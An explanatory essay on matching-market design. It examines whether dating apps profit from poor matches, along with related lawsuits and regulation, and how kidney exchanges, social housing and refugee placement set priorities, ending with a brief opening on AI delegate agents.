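Suppose an app charges $30 a month, and subscribers leave only when they find a partner. If each subscriber has a 5% chance of finding one every month, the average subscriber pays for 20 months, or $600. If the operator improves its matching and the chance rises to 10%, the average subscriber pays for 10 months, and revenue per user falls by half to $300.

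But people also quit because they are fed up. If m is the monthly chance of finding a partner and q is the monthly chance of giving up, then

expected revenue = monthly fee / (m + q)

| Finds a partner (m) | Gives up (q) | Average months paid | Expected revenue | Eventually find a partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 20 | $600 | 100% |
| 10% | 0% | 10 | $300 | 100% |
| 5% | 10% | 6.7 | $200 | 33% |
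| 10% | 3% | 7.7 | $231 | 77% |

In the last two rows, the better app earns more. Each month it loses five more users per hundred to relationships but keeps seven who would have given up. The operator has an incentive to improve matching whenever better matches prevent more departures than they cause.

Reputation can have the same effect. In the first two rows, the better app would catch up if its successes attracted twice as many new subscribers.

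### A model of recommended mismatches

In *(Mis-)Matchmaker*, Gieselmann (2025) works out whom a monopoly matchmaker would recommend to maximize profit. Each user has a type, a measure of their desirability that everyone agrees on. A match is worth the product of the two types to each partner. In every period, a user pays a fee or watches advertisements, and the platform recommends one person. The two see each other's type and leave the platform together if both accept. Otherwise, they can pay or watch advertisements again to keep looking.

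Suppose users are either popular (type 2) or ordinary (type 1). Two popular users get 4 points each from a match, two ordinary users get 1 each, and a mixed pair gets 2 each. Three ordinary users join each side for every popular one. The fee is half a point per period, and hardly anyone leaves without a match.

Pairing popular users with each other, and ordinary users with each other, gives users the most value, but everyone would leave after one period. The operator earns more if it shows popular users another popular person only a quarter of the time. In the other periods it recommends ordinary users, knowing that the popular ones will turn them down. On average, a popular user then waits four periods and pays 2 points for a match worth 4. That leaves 2 points, the same as they would get by settling for an ordinary user, so they are only just willing to wait. Ordinary users meet one another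 half the time, and pay an average of 1 point for a match worth 1.

| Rule | Popular users' wait | Ordinary users' wait | Revenue from one popular and three ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like with like | 1 period | 1 period | 2 |
| Random recommendations | 2.7 periods | 1.6 periods | 3.7 |
| Planned mismatches | 4 periods | 2 periods | 5 |

The table also shows why more data can make matching worse. An operator that can't tell the types apart has to recommend people at random, and popular users who accept only each other wait 2.7 periods. An operator that knows the types can lengthen that wait to four periods.

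Gieselmann finds that the operator sometimes profits from lasting mismatches too. If the operator could choose the fee in this example, it could charge everybody 1.33 points, pair each popular user with an ordinary one straight away and earn 5.3 points. The matches would then be worth 6 points to the four users instead of 7.

An operator with complete freedom over prices would have no reason to do any of this. It could charge popular users 4 points and ordinary users 1, match everyone at once and collect 7. Gieselmann explains why platforms work differently. They can't easily charge each user a high personal price. Apple, for example, caps in-app purchases at $999.99, and most apps offer only a few price tiers. Many people would also rather see advertisements than pay. Doubling the number of advertisements less than doubles the revenue, so a platform can earn more by showing fewer at a time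 over a longer search.

The remaining reason is overconfidence. An ordinary user who believes they are popular rejects other ordinary users and waits for popular ones, who never accept. The overconfident user keeps paying until they leave for some other reason, and spends much more than they expected. If there are enough such users, the operator profits most by designing its fees and recommendations around them.

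The model probably exaggerates the incentive. In it, the operator has no rivals and users are no more likely to leave when recommendations get worse, even though users quitting in frustration reversed the incentive in the $30 example. The model also treats everyone as agreeing on who is desirable, which is doubtful because individual taste was the largest part of attraction in the speed-dating study by Joel and colleagues.

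### Neglect, habit and short lists

An operator can also gain by neglecting part of its service, without sabotaging anything. In *Search, Matching, and Online Platforms*, Antler, Bird and Fershtman (2024) model couples who leave an app together and gradually learn how well they suit each other. A disappointed partner can end the relationship and pay to return.

Faster search makes returning to the service more attractive, so more couples split up and the operator's profit rises. Better information about compatibility also makes returning more attractive, but it improves the matches people already have. Antler and colleagues show that the improvement in existing matches outweighs the added appeal of returning, so fewer people come back and profit falls. The operator therefore has a reason to invest in faster search but not in better compatibility information. Users would gain from either,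 partly because the operator would respond by lowering its fee.

Dating apps have made swiping almost effortless but still can't predict who will get on with whom, which is consistent with operators profiting from poor matches. But the speed-dating results suggest that compatibility is hard to predict even for researchers with no commercial interest.

Matches can also get worse without anyone deciding to make them worse. In *Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners* (Abeliuk, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2024), 287 people played a ten-round game in which an algorithm assigned each player to a slot machine. Players could keep their machine, ask for another or leave with 6 cents for every round remaining. One algorithm maximised players' earnings, while the other maximised how many players asked for a new machine, which it predicted from earlier players' choices.

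The second algorithm got at least 50% more requests, and its players earned less than they would have with random assignment. In the market with the fewest good machines, their average earnings equaled what they could have had by not playing. Yet they were no more likely to leave the game than the other group. Slot machines can't turn anyone down, so we can infer little from the experiment about how large the effect would be on a real app. But it shows how a matching system trained to bring people back could learn to give them mediocre matches, even if its designers never intended it.

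Limiting how many candidates users see can help them, even if it looks like sabotage. Halaburda, Piskorski and Yıldırım (2017), in *Competing by Restricting Choice*, ask why eHarmony, which showed its members only a limited number of people, could charge about 25% more than Match.com, which let them browse freely. A longer list gives a user more people to choose from, but those people also have longer lists, so each is less likely to choose the user. Suppose everyone makes one offer, to their favourite, and tastes are unrelated. A person's favourite then picks them half the time if everyone sees two candidates, but only a tenth of the time if everyone sees ten.

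People who badly want to avoid staying single may therefore pay more for a short list, even if the operator has no special skill at choosing who is on it. Halaburda and colleagues suggest that headhunters can charge more than job sites for a similar reason. So a short list alone is not evidence that the operator is withholding good matches.

### What dating apps sell

Dating apps openly charge for ways to reach people. *Swipe Right to Pay* (2026), a report by Groundwork Collaborative, an American advocacy group that wants tighter regulation, describes how the prices have grown. Tinder was free when it launched in 2012. In 2015, its Plus tier cost $9.99 a month for users under 30, and it now costs $24.99. The Platinum tier costs $49.99 and lets subscribers write to someone before matching and shows their likes sooner. Users can also buy a "boost", which temporarily shows their profile to more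 people.

A boost moves one user up other people's lists by moving others down. If everyone bought one, they would all have paid for the same order as before. An operator that sells boosts therefore profits from crowding, and would earn less from them if it reduced the crowding for free.

Tinder also blurs the pictures of people who have liked a free user, and charges to reveal them. This is the clearest case of an operator charging for a match it could help to make now. Tinder already knows that one person is interested, but the free user may have to swipe for weeks before coming across that person. Tinder is open about this, though, and users can decide whether the shortcut is worth the money.

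Hinge puts some profiles in a separate feed called Standouts, where users must send a "rose" to contact someone. Each user gets one free rose a week, and three more cost $9.99. Groundwork Collaborative says that Hinge deliberately places the people a user would like most out of reach. A Hinge user made much the same complaint to Michigan Public (2024) and called the free version "absolute trash".

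A more innocent explanation is that popular people get too many likes, and a scarce rose shows them who is serious. Both could be true. It would help to know how soon free users see the same people in the ordinary feed. If they seldom do, Hinge is limiting whom free users can see as well as how many roses they can send.

### Lawsuits and regulators

On Valentine's Day 2024, six users sued Match Group in a federal court in California, claiming that its apps Tinder, Hinge and The League are designed to be addictive and encourage "compulsive" use (Ortutay, *Dateless?*, 2024). According to Top Class Actions' *Oksayan, et al. v. MatchGroup Inc* (2024), the complaint described a "perpetual pay-to-play" loop that put profit ahead of users' relationships. Match Group called the claims "preposterous" and said that countless people had met through its apps and then deleted them.

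No court decided who was right. In December 2024, the judge sent the dispute to private arbitration because users had agreed to arbitrate in the terms of service. MLex's *Match Group addictive design litigation terminated in US following arbitration ruling* (2025) reports that the court case had ended by December 2025.

Other suits are also likely to go to arbitration. *Swiping Right to Arbitration* (Morrison and Smithurst, 2025) reports that almost all the major dating apps require users to bring claims individually before an arbitrator. A court also sent a suit about two of Bumble's paid features to arbitration. A more recent proposed class action in New York accuses Match.com of advertising users' "most compatible" matches without first disclosing that they cost extra (Law360, *Match.com Omits That Best Matches Cost Extra, Suit Says*). It doesn't allege that the other matches are worse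 than they could be.

Regulators can sue without users' consent. The FTC (Federal Trade Commission), the main US consumer-protection agency, sued Match Group in 2019, and in August 2025 the company agreed to pay $14 million without admitting liability. The agency alleged that Match.com promised six free months to subscribers who didn't "meet someone special" without making the conditions clear, locked people out of accounts they had paid for after they disputed a bill, and made it hard to cancel. An internal presentation described the cancellation process as "hard to find, tedious, and confusing", according to Mondaq's *FTC Swipes Left on Match Group's Deceptive Advertising and Cancellation Practices*.

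According to Subscription Insider, the FTC also alleged in its original complaint that between 2013 and 2018 Match.com used messages from accounts it had flagged as fraudulent to persuade free users to subscribe. If true, this was worse than recommending a mediocre partner, because some of the senders were probably swindlers. But the allegation concerns how the site sold subscriptions, and the FTC did not accuse it of choosing bad partners for subscribers.

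Users can't easily check for themselves. In October 2026, Ireland's data protection regulator found that Tinder's tool for downloading personal data left out some categories without telling users, or gave only summaries. The regulator imposed a fine of €11 million, according to Smalley (2026) in *Match fined $10 million for alleged Tinder privacy violations*. Tinder is challenging the fine in the Irish High Court, according to The Irish Times' *Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court* (2026).

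### Whether anyone has shown deliberate mismatching

None of these cases and reports shows an operator knowingly recommending worse partners than it could have. The closest thing to an admission is an anecdote from recruitment. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Do Dating Apps Really Want You to Find Love?*, Yue Wu and Paddy Padmanabhan recall a senior executive at an unnamed firm who complained that its matching technology satisfied clients faster than the sales team could replace them. The firm then tried a less effective technology. Wu and Padmanabhan say they are not accusing matchmakers of deliberately providing a poor service.

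Critics mostly argue from the operator's incentive. Groundwork Collaborative refers to "mounting evidence" that apps prevent meaningful matches, but its strongest evidence concerns prices and paywalls. Leiken's opinion piece *Match Group Doesn't Want You to Find Love* (2026) draws on her years of using the apps and on a job at a large technology company, where she heard colleagues discuss how to bring users back. Her account makes it believable that dating apps try to hold people's attention, but it isn't evidence about whom they recommend.

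Gieselmann describes the evidence on outcomes as mixed. Hitsch and colleagues found that an early dating site came close to stable matching, but a 2024 study found that couples who met online were less satisfied with their marriages. Neither finding settles the question, because couples who meet online may differ from others in other ways, and a poor match can be an honest mistake.

An operator can't hide a perfect partner it can't identify, which is the best reason to doubt the strong version of the suspicion. But it does know fairly well who is popular, active and tends to reply, so it could lengthen a search by recommending people who rarely answer.

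### Reputation, competition and network effects

Operators usually reply that an app that didn't work would soon lose its users. Tinder's monthly users in the United States did fall, from 18 million in early 2022 to about 11 million in late 2025, according to Groundwork Collaborative. But an owner can still make money from frustrated users if they move to another of its apps. In the $30 example, suppose everyone who gave up on an app moved once to a sister app with the same price and the same chances. The owner would earn about $333 from each original user if both apps were like the worse one, and about $284 if both were like the better one, so poor matching would again be more profitable.

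Competition between separate owners should help more. Wu and Padmanabhan summarise a model they built with Kaifu Zhang, in which a monopolist is reluctant to lose subscribers who pay a lot, while close competition keeps profit margins low and pushes firms to improve their matching. Abeliuk and colleagues get a similar result from a model in which users who are unhappy with a match are more likely to try a rival. The less likely those users are to come back, the closer the most profitable policy gets to giving everyone the best possible match.

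How much dating apps compete with each other is disputed. According to Groundwork Collaborative, Tinder has about 25% of the American market, Bumble 24% and Hinge 18%. Match Group owns both Tinder and Hinge. Gieselmann also cites research suggesting that users treat Tinder and Bumble almost as separate products. If so, even the two big companies may put little pressure on each other.

Network effects, the benefit users get from an app having many other users, protect against poor matching less than they seem to. They give an app a reason not to drive people away, but every couple that leaves also makes the app less useful to those who remain. In Wu and Padmanabhan's model, this strengthens the incentive to hold back on technology. A large app can also keep dissatisfied users because everyone else is there. Patient users further weaken the pressure to match people well, since they will put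 up with a cheaper and less effective service.

### Changing how users pay

If monthly fees cause the problem, an operator could charge once. *Pricing Strategies for Online Dating Platforms* (Cui and Hamilton, 2022) compares a subscription with a single price for the whole search. In the model, an operator that knows users' preferences shows them the worst candidates it can if it charges by subscription, and the best if it charges a single price. The single price also earns the operator more when serving each user costs little, and under some further conditions it helps more people find a partner.

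It is therefore puzzling that nearly all apps use subscriptions. Cui and Hamilton suggest that the reason is a lack of trust. If users pay at the start, the operator has no further reason to work for them, and if they pay at the end, it has to find out whether they succeeded and collect the money. Their model assumes that both sides keep to the contract.

To see how much this matters, suppose serving each user in the $30 example costs $2 a month. Each month, 5% of users on the worse app find a partner and 10% give up, compared with 10% and 3% on the better one.

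| Payment | Worse app | Better app |
|---|---|---|
| $300 at the start, less running costs | $287 | $285 |
| $400 on success, before running costs | $133 | $308 |

When users pay at the start, the operator no longer profits from keeping them, but it also gains nothing if they leave with a partner rather than giving up. The worse app even earns slightly more because its users leave sooner. Only reputation would give the operator a reason to make better matches. Selective Search, an expensive American matchmaking service, partly addresses this by promising a set number of introductions, though clients can check the number more easily than the quality.

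Charging only for successful matches gives the operator a reason to make good ones, but it is hard to run. A couple could avoid paying by claiming they had broken up, and the operator would have to define success. If success meant six months together, the operator might favor people who commit quickly over people who choose well, and neglect anyone who is hard to match. Match.com's guarantee was a mild version of this remedy, and the dispute over it shows how conditions can weaken such a promise. Subscribers for whom the service hadn't worked could get six more months of it, but only if they had gotten a photo approved within a week and contacted five different members every month.

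Personalised prices would remove the operator's motive for mismatching users in Gieselmann's model, but users have good reasons to dislike them. Tinder agreed to pay $60.5 million to settle claims that it had charged older Californians more for its premium tiers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tinder $60.5 Million Age Bias Class Action Deal Gets Early Nod* (2026). Tinder also still charged by the month, so older users paid more but the operator still didn't gain from matching them quickly.

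A simpler remedy is to make it easy to leave. The FTC's settlement requires simple cancellation, and Groundwork Collaborative wants cancellation rights for all users of dating apps. Such rules also affect matching, because letting frustrated users leave quickly moves the operator away from the first two rows of the original table, where bad matching is profitable, and toward the last two.

A non-profit or public operator has no subscription revenue to protect. FirstDate and the Aphrodite Project show that such services can exist, but not yet that they match people better. Such operators may have less money for improving their methods, and managers who need to show results can favour whatever is easiest to count, such as introductions. Participants can also have private incentives even when the central operator is not run for profit, as when hospitals keep their easiest kidney matches out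 of a shared exchange.

### When employers pay

Hiring platforms mostly charge employers, so the operator gains nothing directly from keeping a nurse out of work. Its incentives depend on what the employer pays for. Suppose a hospital pays a job site $1 each time a nurse clicks on its vacancy. The site earns $200 if it shows the vacancy to all 200 nurses and they all click and apply, but only $10 if it shows it to just the ten most suitable. Showing it to everyone gives the hospital 190 extra applications to read, and 190 nurses may each waste an evening applying. Gieselmann cites a study by Gürtzgen and colleagues which found that online job search increased the share of unsuitable applicants, though the ease of applying online could cause that regardless of how sites charge.

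Employers are better able than daters to resist an operator that profits from poor matches. A hospital that hires every month can compare how many good nurses it finds through each site for what it spends, and move its advertising to the better ones. It also regularly has new vacancies, so a site that fills one quickly doesn't necessarily lose a customer.

Payment on success works better here too, because the employer knows whom it hired. Recruitment agencies commonly charge a fee for each hire, which removes the reward for useless clicks. But the fee rewards an agency for filling the post, whether or not the job suits the nurse. If she leaves after a year, the agency may earn a second fee for replacing her. Employers often ask for a refund when a recruit leaves within a few months, and a longer refund period would give the agency more reason to care whether she wants to stay.

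## Kidney exchange and social housing, where public bodies set priorities

A council with an empty flat ranks the households on its waiting list by a rule, and shouldn't choose tenants by its own taste. The rule may put a family in a damp basement ahead of a single man who has waited longer. Economists call such a ranking a priority, meaning the strength of a person's claim under a rule that somebody else has set, usually based on need, expected benefit or time waited. They distinguish it from a preference, which is what a participant wants.

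The distinction between preferences and priorities affects both welfare and stability. A hospital that hires its favourite nurse is better off, so an operator can count that as a gain, but a flat gains nothing from its tenant. Stability also becomes a question of fairness. Suppose Ana would rather have Ben's flat than her own, and the council ranked her above him for it. She can complain that the council broke its own rule, a complaint economists call justified envy, but she can't make a private deal with the flat as a nurse might with a hospital.

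### How a kidney exchange finds its swaps

In the United Kingdom, the public body NHS Blood and Transplant runs a kidney exchange four times a year. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026) sets out the rules in force since 10 April 2026. The process has five steps:

1. Hospitals register each patient with a willing donor, along with medical details such as blood type. They also enter the maximum donor age for that patient and any preferred quality of tissue match.
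2. Software draws an arrow from one pair to another wherever the first pair's donor could give to the second pair's patient.
3. It lists the possible cycles, which are closed loops of two or three pairs, and the possible chains, which start with an altruistic donor who has no patient in mind.
4. It selects a set of cycles and chains that uses nobody twice and does best on the programme's objective.
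5. Laboratories check the matches, and surgeons operate.

Patients' wishes therefore work mainly as limits on what the software may propose. Within those limits, the programme decides who gets a kidney.

The usual objective in kidney exchange is to maximise the total weight of the patients who receive a transplant. If every weight is 1, this is the number of transplants. Allowing cycles of three patient-donor pairs makes the problem NP-hard, but software can still solve it for real exchanges.

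Cycles stay short because surgeons normally operate on all the donors at the same time. Otherwise, a donor whose own patient already had a kidney could back out, leaving another patient without a kidney even though that patient's donor had already given one. Chains are safer because each pair can receive a kidney before giving one.

### A three-way swap that leaves out the hardest patient

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which helping the most people means leaving out the patient who is hardest to match. Type O patients can take only type O kidneys, which also suit patients of every other blood type. Type AB patients can take a kidney of any blood type, but AB kidneys suit only them.

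| Pair | Patient | Donor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB | O |
| 2 | O | A |
| 3 | A | AB |
| 4 | O | AB |

The first pair's blood types are compatible, so something else, such as antibodies, must prevent a direct transplant. Donor 1 can give to patient 2, donor 2 to patient 3, and donor 3 to patient 1, which makes three transplants. Alternatively, pairs 1 and 4 can swap, which makes two. Both plans use donor 1, so the exchange can carry out only one of them.

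Patient 4 needs the scarcest kind of kidney and has a donor whose kidney is the least useful to others, so patient 4 may wait a long time for another chance. But patient 1 gets a kidney either way, so choosing the two-way swap means saving patient 4 instead of patients 2 and 3. If everyone else has a weight of 1, an exchange would choose that swap only if patient 4's weight were more than 2.

The risk of failure can change which swap is better. If each planned transplant independently has a chance p of passing the final checks, and one failure cancels the whole swap, the three-way swap produces 3p³ transplants on average and the two-way swap produces 2p². The three-way swap is better only if p is above two-thirds.

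The British rules allow for this by first maximising the number of two-way swaps, including any that could go ahead within a three-way swap if one pair dropped out. They then maximise the number of transplants. In the example, pairs 1 and 2 could still swap without pair 3, so the British rules also select the three-way swap. If antibodies ruled out every two-way swap within the three-way swap, the rules would select the separate two-way swap and save patient 4.

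### From lay people's choices to weights

Committees usually set the weights, often without explaining them. Freedman and colleagues tried to derive them from the public's judgements. They first asked 100 people, recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks, what a kidney policy should and shouldn't take into account. The factors people most often considered acceptable were age, health-related behaviour and general health, so the researchers used these to create eight imaginary patients. Each was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Another 289 people then chose between the two patients in every possible pair.

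Respondents chose the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94% of that patient's comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in 6%. The researchers turned these choices into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, in which

chance of choosing patient i over patient j = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the two patients' scores. The most popular patient scored 1, and an otherwise identical patient with cancer scored 0.24, so the model predicts that people choose the first about 81% of the time. This doesn't mean that they think saving the first patient is four times as important. As with the chatbot ratings discussed earlier, the score mixes how many people agree with how much they care.

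Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties between plans with the same number of transplants. They had never asked whether people would save two patients of one kind over three of another, so they had no basis for that trade-off.

In simulations of five years of daily matching, the tie-breaking rule and the standard algorithm each matched about 62% of pairs. But the standard algorithm matched all eight kinds of patient at about the same rate, while the tie-breaking rule matched the most popular kind nearly twice as often as the least popular. Almost all the change was among pairs with a type O patient or an AB donor, because other pairs usually found a match under either method. When the researchers replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, the results barely changed.

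This tie-breaker would greatly affect the patients who already have the worst chances. Pooling everyone's answers also gives the majority more power than its size suggests. As *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) points out, an algorithm that uses a single set of scores will always choose one kind of patient over another. If 60% of people favour one kind of patient and 40% the other, the first kind wins every such tie.

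### Whether people's judgements are stable enough to copy

People also reason in ways that a list of weights can't capture. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney. Ten used thresholds or similar rules. Some, for example, ignored time on the waiting list until it reached five years, when they thought dialysis became more dangerous. Some participants gave priority to patients with children, while others thought this unfair to the childless. A single weight for heavy drinking also wouldn't show why it counted against a patient. One person might think drinking could damage the new kidney, while another might think the patient was to blame.

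Four of the 20 participants changed their minds during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements. Most thought AI could be useful here, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) tested whether people give the same answer twice, in two small studies with up to ten sessions over two weeks. In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues analysed answers from 404 people, who made 60 comparisons between patients in each of three to five sessions, with six comparisons repeated throughout. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6–20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour.

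This instability limits what a model can learn. One type of model, trained separately on each person's answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent. Predictions for the least consistent group also tended to get worse over later sessions.

Many people relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on, either because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. An operator should probably ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow those that reflect clearer priorities, but it can't tell them apart from the choices alone. Since the order of the scores matters more than their size, an operator could at least check whether the order stays the same when people answer again, and use a lottery where it doesn't. The participants were also lay people judging imaginary patients, and doctors might be more consistent.

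### Why hospitals keep easy pairs back

A national exchange can only match the pairs that hospitals submit. A hospital might have two easy pairs that can swap with each other. In the national exchange, each could swap with a hard pair from elsewhere, so four patients would get kidneys instead of two. But the hospital's own patients gain nothing from this and may have to wait. If there is only one hard pair elsewhere, the exchange can make just two transplants whichever pairs it matches, and one of the hospital's patients may miss out. A hospital acting for its own patients therefore has good reason to do the easy swap itself and send only hard pairs to the exchange.

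*Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) found that American hospitals arranged most exchange transplants themselves instead of using national platforms. It estimated that fixing the market's failures could increase transplants by 30–63%. An NBER summary of the same title puts exchange transplants at about 800 a year, so the gain would be roughly 240 to 500. The range is wide because it comes from a model of how transplants depend on the size and mix of the pool, not from a trial.

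Agarwal and colleagues give two reasons for the loss. Hospitals bear costs but don't receive the full benefit their patients get, and platforms don't reward hospitals properly for the pairs they submit. The remedy is either to make participation compulsory or to combine better rewards with changes to how hospitals are paid. For example, a platform could give a hospital that submits an easy pair credit to raise the priority of one of its hard pairs later.

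Britain comes close to requiring hospitals to use its national kidney sharing scheme. A hospital may arrange a local swap only for a pair whose national exchange fell through because of another hospital, and a panel must approve it. Germany may face the same problem as America if it sets up a national programme without such rules. In the simulations in *Designing a kidney exchange program in Germany*, transplant centres sometimes did better by holding pairs back, which reduced the total number of transplants. Allowing three-way swaps and altruistic donors made joining more attractive.

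The US national programme changed its priority points to help hard-to-match patients and to avoid using up its easy-to-match pairs too quickly. *An Early Look at the OPTN Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program* (Booker, Leishman and colleagues, 2021) found no statistically significant change at first. Changing the points can't do much if hospitals never submit their easy-to-match pairs.

### The rules in Britain, the United States and India

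When several possible plans do equally well on the number and type of swaps, the British scheme uses a score to choose between them. Each patient gets 50 points for every earlier quarterly run they took part in, up to 50 for having antibodies against many donors, up to 15 for a good tissue match and 3 if the donors are close in age, so two earlier runs count for more than the other three factors combined. Drinking, having children and having a criminal record don't affect the score.

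Altruistic donors pose a harder problem, because each can either give directly to a high-priority patient on the national waiting list or start a chain that helps two or three people. High-priority patients have waited longest or are hardest to match. Until recently they always came first, but in 2024 NHS Blood and Transplant updated its measure of how hard each patient is to match. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Offering of Non-Directed Altruistic Donors to Tier A Recipients* shows what followed:

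| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic donors | 63 | 65 |
| who gave to a high-priority patient | 7 | 26 |
| who started a chain | 42 | 24 |
| who gave to the waiting list after finding no chain | 14 | 15 |
| Patients who got a kidney as a result | 129 | 105 |

24 fewer people got kidneys, even though there were two more donors. But the high-priority patients needed the help more. Between 2020 and 2025, the typical high-priority patient had antibodies against 93% of donors, compared with 2% for the first patient in a chain. Chains also disadvantage type O patients on the waiting list. Half the donors who started chains were type O, compared with only 6% of the donors at the end, whose kidneys go to the list.

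The kidney advisory group voted on the options in early 2026. Under the new policy, high-priority patients have first claim on kidneys from altruistic donors before the January and July matching runs, but not before the April and October runs. The compromise is crude, but the policy states it openly and sets a review for February 2027.

The American programme also ranks possible matches by points set out in its published policy. UNOS's *KPD system priority points updated* announces new points and a remedy for failed exchanges. If a donor gives a kidney but the exchange fails before their own patient receives one, that patient gets 1,000,000 priority points, according to OPTN (2019), the network that sets US transplant policy. Patients whose exchanges fail outside the national programme do not get these points. HRSA's *Policies* shows that the programme's rules on blood types and donor checks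 changed again in September 2025.

India is still building a national exchange. Each swap in the country needs prior approval from an authorisation committee, according to The Week (2025). India's transplant society has written matching software and offered it to the national transplant organisation, Deccan Herald reports. The government launched national guidelines on swaps in August 2026, according to IANS's *Record 20,000 organ transplants achieved in 2025* (2026). Roth (2026), in *Kidney exchange in India at a national scale*, quotes an expert consensus that exchanges should begin within cities, then expand to states and then the whole country.

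Starting locally makes sense because Indian donors travel to the recipient's hospital, whereas Britain and the United States transport the kidney. The Supreme Court of India has also noted that some states haven't adopted the national transplant rules. But local exchanges can already arrange many transplants. At one institute in Ahmedabad, 86 of 302 living-donor transplants in 2025 were swaps, according to Indian Transplant Newsletter's *Gujarat's Successful Swap Transplant Model*.

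### Waiting lists, lotteries and bids for social housing

Unlike kidney patients, people who need a home often care a lot about which one they get. The simplest system is a waiting list that offers each vacant home to whoever applied first. It is easy to understand, but it favours people who were able to wait. Most English councils therefore rank households by need, then by waiting time among those with similar needs. The law requires them to give reasonable preference to certain groups, including homeless people and those in overcrowded homes.

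A lottery gives every eligible household the same chance. New York City uses lotteries for many of its affordable flats. They are cheap to run and hard to manipulate, but a family in a shelter has no better odds than one in a cramped flat unless the city adds priorities.

Choice-based letting, which began in the Dutch city of Delft around 1990 and later spread through England, gives tenants more say. The landlord advertises its vacant homes, households bid for the ones they want, and each home goes to the eligible bidder with the highest priority. The bids involve no money. The system works less well for people who struggle to use a website, so some councils place bids for homeless applicants, who may then get an offer they didn't choose.

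When applicants can choose their homes, fewer homes go to the poorest. When a council instead offers homes at random, people with somewhere tolerable to live often refuse, so the homes go to those desperate enough to accept anything. Daniel Waldinger measured this trade-off in *Targeting In-Kind Transfers through Market Design* (2021), using public housing applications in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Removing choice would have directed more homes to the worst-off applicants but reduced tenants' welfare by more than 30%. Giving extra priority to people in severe need seems a better way to reach them than making the offers worse.

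### Scoring homeless people and placing refugees

Many American cities have ranked homeless people using a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which asks about health, drug use, violence and time on the street. A single adult who scored 8 or more out of 17 was usually considered for permanent housing with support. People's own wishes mattered mainly when they accepted or refused an offer.

The answers were also a poor measure of need. Molly Brown and colleagues found in 2018 that people's scores often changed when they answered again, and other researchers found that Black people tended to score lower than white people. People lost points if they didn't want to tell a stranger about drugs or abuse, and could gain points if they knew how the scoring worked. Deferred acceptance can protect people who report their preferences honestly, but it can't stop anyone from misreporting their needs. In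 2020, the developer announced that it would phase out the questionnaire.

Refugee agencies have tried predicting outcomes instead. In *Improving Refugee Integration Through Data-Driven Algorithmic Assignment* (2018), Kirk Bansak and colleagues trained a model on past placements in the United States and Switzerland to estimate each refugee's chance of finding work in each place. They estimated that using these predictions to assign refugees would raise employment by roughly 40–70%. They got that figure by reassigning past refugees in a simulation, so it depends on the predictions being accurate for places where those refugees never lived. The American agency HIAS began using related software in 2018, and its staff could overrule the suggestions.

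Neither system started by asking refugees to rank places, although American agencies try to place people near relatives. Refugees in the United States can move afterwards if they dislike the placement, but in Switzerland they generally need permission to change canton, so a mistake there is harder to correct.

A later proposal by Avidit Acharya, Bansak and Jens Hainmueller does use refugees' rankings. It meets their wishes as far as it can while keeping average predicted employment above a minimum. Say Samira has a 50% chance of work in Geneva and 30% in Bern, while Daoud has 40% in Geneva and 35% in Bern, and each canton has one place. Sending Samira to Geneva and Daoud to Bern gives the higher average, 42.5%. But Samira wants to live near her sister in Bern, and Daoud prefers Geneva. Meeting both wishes lowers the average to 35%, which is acceptable if the minimum is 34% but not if it is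 40%. An explicit minimum makes it clear how much predicted employment would be lost by granting Samira's wish and when that loss is too large to allow, though somebody still has to set the minimum.

### When public values should override users' wishes

Public values are the best basis for deciding who gets a kidney. Every patient wants one, so their preferences can't settle who goes first. A patient who could buy or argue their way up the list would also push someone else down. The same is true of deciding which household gets the next social housing flat.

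The argument is much weaker for deciding which flat a household gets. If two families with equal claims would each rather have the other's flat, a council that refuses to let them swap usually makes both worse off and helps nobody. Refugee placement falls in between. Taxpayers benefit if Samira finds work, so the public has a stake in where she lives, but she bears most of the consequences and may estimate the value of her sister's help with childcare more accurately than the model does. An agency should need a good reason to refuse her, such as a shortage of places in Bern, rather than just a slightly lower prediction.

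It is also hard to say who speaks for the public. Survey volunteers have no mandate, and Freedman and colleagues say that a real exchange would need to involve patients, donors and medical staff. Surveys are probably more useful for ruling out criteria than for setting exact weights. In the interviews by Keswani and colleagues, almost everyone rejected race, gender and religion as criteria without prompting, but participants split 14 to 6 and 12 to 8 on the two comparisons everyone saw. Experts can say who is likely to survive a transplant, but not how many extra years of life justify passing over someone who has waited longer.

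An accountable body should make that choice, publish it and let the people affected challenge it. This matters even for technical updates. Britain's new measure of how hard patients are to match also let some patients overtake others who had waited longer or were more disadvantaged, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Kidney Offering Scheme Tier A Simulations*. The advisory group could respond because it had figures on who was gaining.

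Even an elected body has to decide which members of the public to put first. New York City used to reserve half the flats in its housing lotteries for people who already lived in the neighbourhood. Supporters said this protected residents from being priced out, while opponents sued, arguing that it kept the city segregated. In 2024 the city agreed to reduce the share to 20%, and later to 15%.

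## When each side has its own AI agent

Each user could have a delegate, an AI agent that acts for that user alone, instead of sharing one matchmaker. The nurse's delegate would look for vacancies, apply and haggle over pay, and the hospital's delegate would reply. The delegates could negotiate directly, or each could submit a ranking to a common procedure such as deferred acceptance.

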